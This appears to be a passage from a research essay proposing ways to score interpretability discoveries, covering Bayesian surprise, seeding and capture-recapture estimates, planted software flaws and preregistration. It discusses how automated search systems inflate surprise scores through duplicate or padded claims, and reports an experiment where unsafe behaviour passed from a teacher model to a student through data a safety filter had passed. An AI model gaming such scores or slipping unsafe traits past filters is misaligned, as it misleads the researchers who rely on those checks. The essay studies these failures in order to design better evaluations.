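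This is a proposal for interpretability, but a related measure already guides automated research. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, describe a system, also called AutoDS, that invents hypotheses about a dataset and writes code to test them. It asks a language model several times whether a hypothesis is true, first without the results and then with them. The answers give a distribution over $\theta$, the probability that the data support the hypothesis. *Bayesian surprise* measures how far the results have moved it:

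$$\mathrm{BS} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\theta \mid \text{results})\,\big\|\,P(\theta)\big).$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Suppose two of ten answers are "true" before the results and nine of ten are "true" afterwards. The method represents the earlier belief as a Beta(3, 9) distribution, with mean 0.25, and the later belief as Beta(12, 10), with mean about 0.55. The surprise is about 3.5 bits, and the result counts as a discovery because the mean has crossed one half.

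The simpler weight would give 2 bits for a probability of 0.25. The two measures agree when a forecaster's belief in a yes-or-no claim moves from $q$ to certainty, because the divergence is then $-\log_2 q$.

On 21 datasets, AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more results that surprised its language model than other search methods did with the same budget. People with postgraduate degrees in science and technology also found 67% of these results surprising. When the search instead asked the language model whether each hypothesis was surprising, people agreed only 11% of the time. This is good evidence for measuring a change in the model's belief instead of asking it about surprise directly. Still, about a third of AutoDiscovery's findings surprised the model but not the people. A test could guard against this by scoring each claim with the highest probability that any group of forecasters gave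 it. If experts gave a claim a probability of 1/64 and language models gave it 1/4, it would earn 2 bits.

A searcher can inflate a surprise score by reporting the same discovery several times. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* that AutoDiscovery did this without anyone intending it, because it compared every result with the language model's original beliefs. When they showed the model the 25 most similar earlier results before asking for its prior, the average number of surprises per run fell from 85.1 to 53.3. Experts agreed that earlier results were informative about 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

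The remedy is to score each claim by its probability given the claims already confirmed. Suppose two claims each have a prior probability of 1/64, but the second is 95% likely once the first is known. Scoring them separately would give a total of 12 bits, while scoring the second given the first gives about 6.07.

Another way to cheat is to add pointless detail. A claim with ten independent details, each with a 50% chance of being true, earns 10 bits even if it is useless. The test therefore needs to require relevance, such as a minimum effect on the model's output.

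Errors are harder to deal with, because false claims are often surprising. A check might pass 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. If half of the submitted claims are true, about 94% of those that pass are true. If only one in 64 is true, about 20% of those that pass are true, so most of the 6-bit rewards would go to false claims. Claims that can earn larger rewards therefore need stricter checks. In this example, a second independent check of the same quality would raise the 20% to about 80%.

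### Estimating what nobody found

Researchers can use planted structure to help estimate how much unplanted structure a search has missed, as well as to grade the analysts. The textbook chapter *Software Quality* recounts that Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this for software in 1972. One tester adds known errors to a program, and others look for errors of any kind. If planted and unplanted errors are equally easy to find, the searchers should find about the same share of both.

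Let $S$ be the number of plants, $s$ the number found and $u$ the number of confirmed unplanted finds. The estimated total of unplanted structures is

$$\hat U = \frac{uS}{s}.$$

If analysts find eight of 20 planted structures and confirm 12 unplanted ones, and both kinds are equally easy to find, the estimated total of unplanted structures is $12 \times 20/8 = 30$, so the analysts have missed about 18. But if planted structures are twice as easy to find, the analysts have found only 20% of the unplanted ones, and the estimated total is 60.

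Small numbers add further uncertainty. With eight finds out of 20, the true chance of finding a plant could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. Even if plants and other structures were equally easy to find, the total could then be anywhere from about 19 to 63. The formula also fails if nobody finds a plant. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, gives an adjusted version that avoids this problem. It estimates the total number of errors, plants included, as

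$$\frac{(n+1)(S+1)}{s+1} - 1,$$

where $n$ is the number of errors found, both planted and unplanted. In the example, $n = 20$ and the total is 48, or 28 without the plants.

The same report describes a method that needs no plants, borrowed from wildlife surveys. Biologists catch some animals, tag and release them, and see how many of the next catch have tags. In the software version, two people search for errors independently. If they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ errors, with $c$ in common, the estimated total is $n_1n_2/c$. Two teams that confirm 15 and 12 structures in a model, with six in common, would estimate a total of 30, so together they would have found 21 and missed about nine.

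This *capture-recapture* estimate will be too low if some structures are easy for everyone to find, because the teams will find many of the same ones, and too high if the teams use very different tools and so find few of the same structures. For two teams that both rely on SAEs, the main risk is an underestimate, because neither may find a structure that SAEs can't represent.

Ecologists also estimate how many species they have missed from how often they saw the rarest ones. *STADS* (2018) applied this idea to *fuzzing*, which means testing software with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Nobody seems to have applied it to interpretability, and its accuracy is still uncertain even for software. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposed a way to test that accuracy.

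### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

Software security has the best evidence on whether planted flaws are easier to find than real ones, and much of it is discouraging. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers on programs with planted flaws, using more than 80 years of processor time. The programs also contained at least 50 real flaws that others had already reported. The fuzzers found many hundreds of the planted flaws but none of these real ones.

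The result exaggerates the difference in difficulty. The experimenters had not switched on the memory checks needed to detect most of the real flaws, so these would have gone unnoticed even if a fuzzer had triggered them. Seventeen of the real flaws could appear only with program settings that nobody used. But the planted flaws were also easier to reach. Of 204 planted in three of the programs, 172 were at most one step away from code that the fuzzers reached within an hour. In the database program SQLite, the fuzzers never reached about a third of the code run by inputs known to trigger its real flaws.

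Some tools could also exploit the way the flaws had been planted. Many flaws were each triggered by a specific number stored in the program itself. A fuzzer called AFL found 15 of 861 planted flaws without help, and 655 when given a list of the numbers in the program. The traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations are a close parallel in interpretability.

How closely planted flaws resemble real ones may depend on how they are made. *Mutation analysis* makes many small changes throughout a program, such as replacing one variable with another. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that the resulting faults are valid substitutes for real ones because they resemble them in form and effect. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) cites evidence that the flaws planted by LAVA, the system behind most of Bundt and colleagues' tests, do not resemble real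 ones. For interpretability, this favours varied planted structures, mixed into ordinary training data, over dozens made by one method.

Teams in AIxCC found 54 of 70 handmade planted flaws and 18 real ones. The seeding formula then gives a rough estimate of 23 real flaws in total, of which the teams missed only five. That total seems far too low for 54 million lines of code. If the planted flaws were ten times as easy to find as the real ones, the total would be about 233. Even the number of planted flaws is uncertain. DARPA's results page gives the share found as 86%, while the presentation gives 77%. Both would be right if the organisers later removed seven planted flaws from the count, since 54 is 77% of 70 and 86% of 63.

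The real flaws left in well-tested software are also harder to find than average because earlier testers have removed the easy ones. A newly trained model has not had this scrutiny, so its planted and unplanted structures might differ less in how hard they are to find, but nobody has measured this.

### Preregistration

Surprise weights require a record of what people expected. Researchers in medicine and psychology often *preregister* their studies by publishing a dated plan of their hypotheses and methods before they begin. In interpretability, such a plan could list the structures the analysts expect to find, the tools and settings they will use, and what will count as confirmation. Readers could then see which findings the analysts had expected. They could also see how many searches found nothing, which papers now rarely report.

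Critics worry that preregistration would make research more confirmatory. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the debate as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. The sceptic cites a study that explored how a language model transfers knowledge between languages, and asks how the researchers could have foreseen what they would find. He adds that if preregistered work comes to seem more trustworthy, supervisors will steer students towards hypotheses that are easy to register. His opponent replies that exploratory studies need not be preregistered, and that researchers should be free to relabel a study as exploratory when their plans change.

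The worry is justified if registration means committing to a hypothesis. A discovery study can instead register its procedure and a list of expectations, and treat departures from the list as its main results. Lange and colleagues, who surveyed 115 articles in biostatistics, argue that most published research on methods is exploratory even when it looks confirmatory. Labeling such work as exploratory would not make it less valuable.

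A deeper objection is that the date of a hypothesis doesn't affect whether it is true. Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, argues that readers can judge a result just as well from a clear rationale, open data and code, and tests of whether the conclusion survives other reasonable analyses. This argument is persuasive for most claims about a model, since anyone with the weights can repeat a causal check. But whether a finding was unanticipated depends on what people believed beforehand, which readers can learn from a dated list but not from open data.

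Researchers can cheat by exploring the model first and registering their plans afterwards. This is easier to prevent in a testbed than in most studies, because the organisers can withhold the model until they receive the plans.

### Automated agents

AI agents make these safeguards more urgent because they can produce far more claims than people can check. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that researches how AI models work. One agent draws on 13,000 studies to propose hypotheses, a second runs experiments with a library of 32 methods, a third checks the results, and a fourth decides what to revise.

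Wang and colleagues graded the system on how reliably it reproduced 16 existing papers, and on ratings of how novel, important and testable its hypotheses were. Reproducing a known result is confirmation, and the ratings, like earlier ratings of interestingness, are opinions. Neither measure shows how many of the new hypotheses are true.

Its experiments include a good no-plant control. In one experiment, the system trained a "teacher" model to give unsafe advice about laboratories, kept only the answers that a filter judged safe, and trained a "student" on them. The student gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of test questions with pictures, compared with 20.3% for a model without this training. The control, a student of an ordinary teacher, gave unsafe responses to 18.3%, so training on laboratory advice does not by itself explain the increase. The control can't rule out that the filter missed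 some subtly unsafe answers.

Surprise weights would probably give this finding only moderate credit. Earlier studies had shown that a teacher's preferences can pass to a student through unrelated data such as lists of numbers. Forecasters who knew those studies might well have expected something similar.

The system revises its hypotheses and experiments until the results hold up or its budget runs out. If each attempt had a 5% chance of passing by accident, ten independent attempts would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false success. The checking agent also repeats successful experiments with other methods, datasets or models, which should catch some false successes. A test of such systems should still record every attempt and hold back some data for a single final check.

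The table shows how much of the proposed design exists.

| Part of the test | Already in use | Still a proposal for interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden plants of several kinds | AIxCC | One model with an undisclosed number of plants |
| Credit for off-list findings | AIxCC; informally, the Commit0 case | An outside judge with fixed causal checks |
| Penalty for false claims | AIxCC | A charge for each false claim about a model's internals |
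| Controls | Random networks; harmless decoy models; Mechanist's ordinary teachers | All of these in one test, hidden from the analysts |
| Credit for surprise | AutoDiscovery | Weights based on recorded forecasts |
| Estimate of what was missed | Software testing | Seeding or capture-recapture with confirmed structures |
| Preregistration | Medicine and psychology | Dated lists of expected structures |

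### The objection that every plant was anticipated

Someone thought of every structure planted in a testbed, so a tool that finds them all might still miss structure that would not have occurred to a designer. The objection that a testbed can never measure discovery is therefore right about the planted structures.

Designers can weaken the objection by having a program plant random rules that no person has read, as with *Pando*'s random decision trees. They would still have anticipated the form of the rules, however, and random rules are unlikely to resemble what a network learns from real data.

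The plants in this design serve mainly to test whether the analysts can find anything at all and to help estimate what they have missed. The surprise weights give most of the credit to off-list findings. A contest built around plants can also produce discoveries, as AIxCC did when it turned up 18 real flaws.

In a stricter test, analysts would submit claims about unknown motifs in a protein language model, and the organisers would wait to see which ones biologists confirmed over the following years. Nobody could have planted those motifs or listed them in an answer key in advance. Results would come slowly, and a correct claim might go untested indefinitely. The biologists would also have to work without seeing the claims, which might otherwise influence which motifs they looked for.
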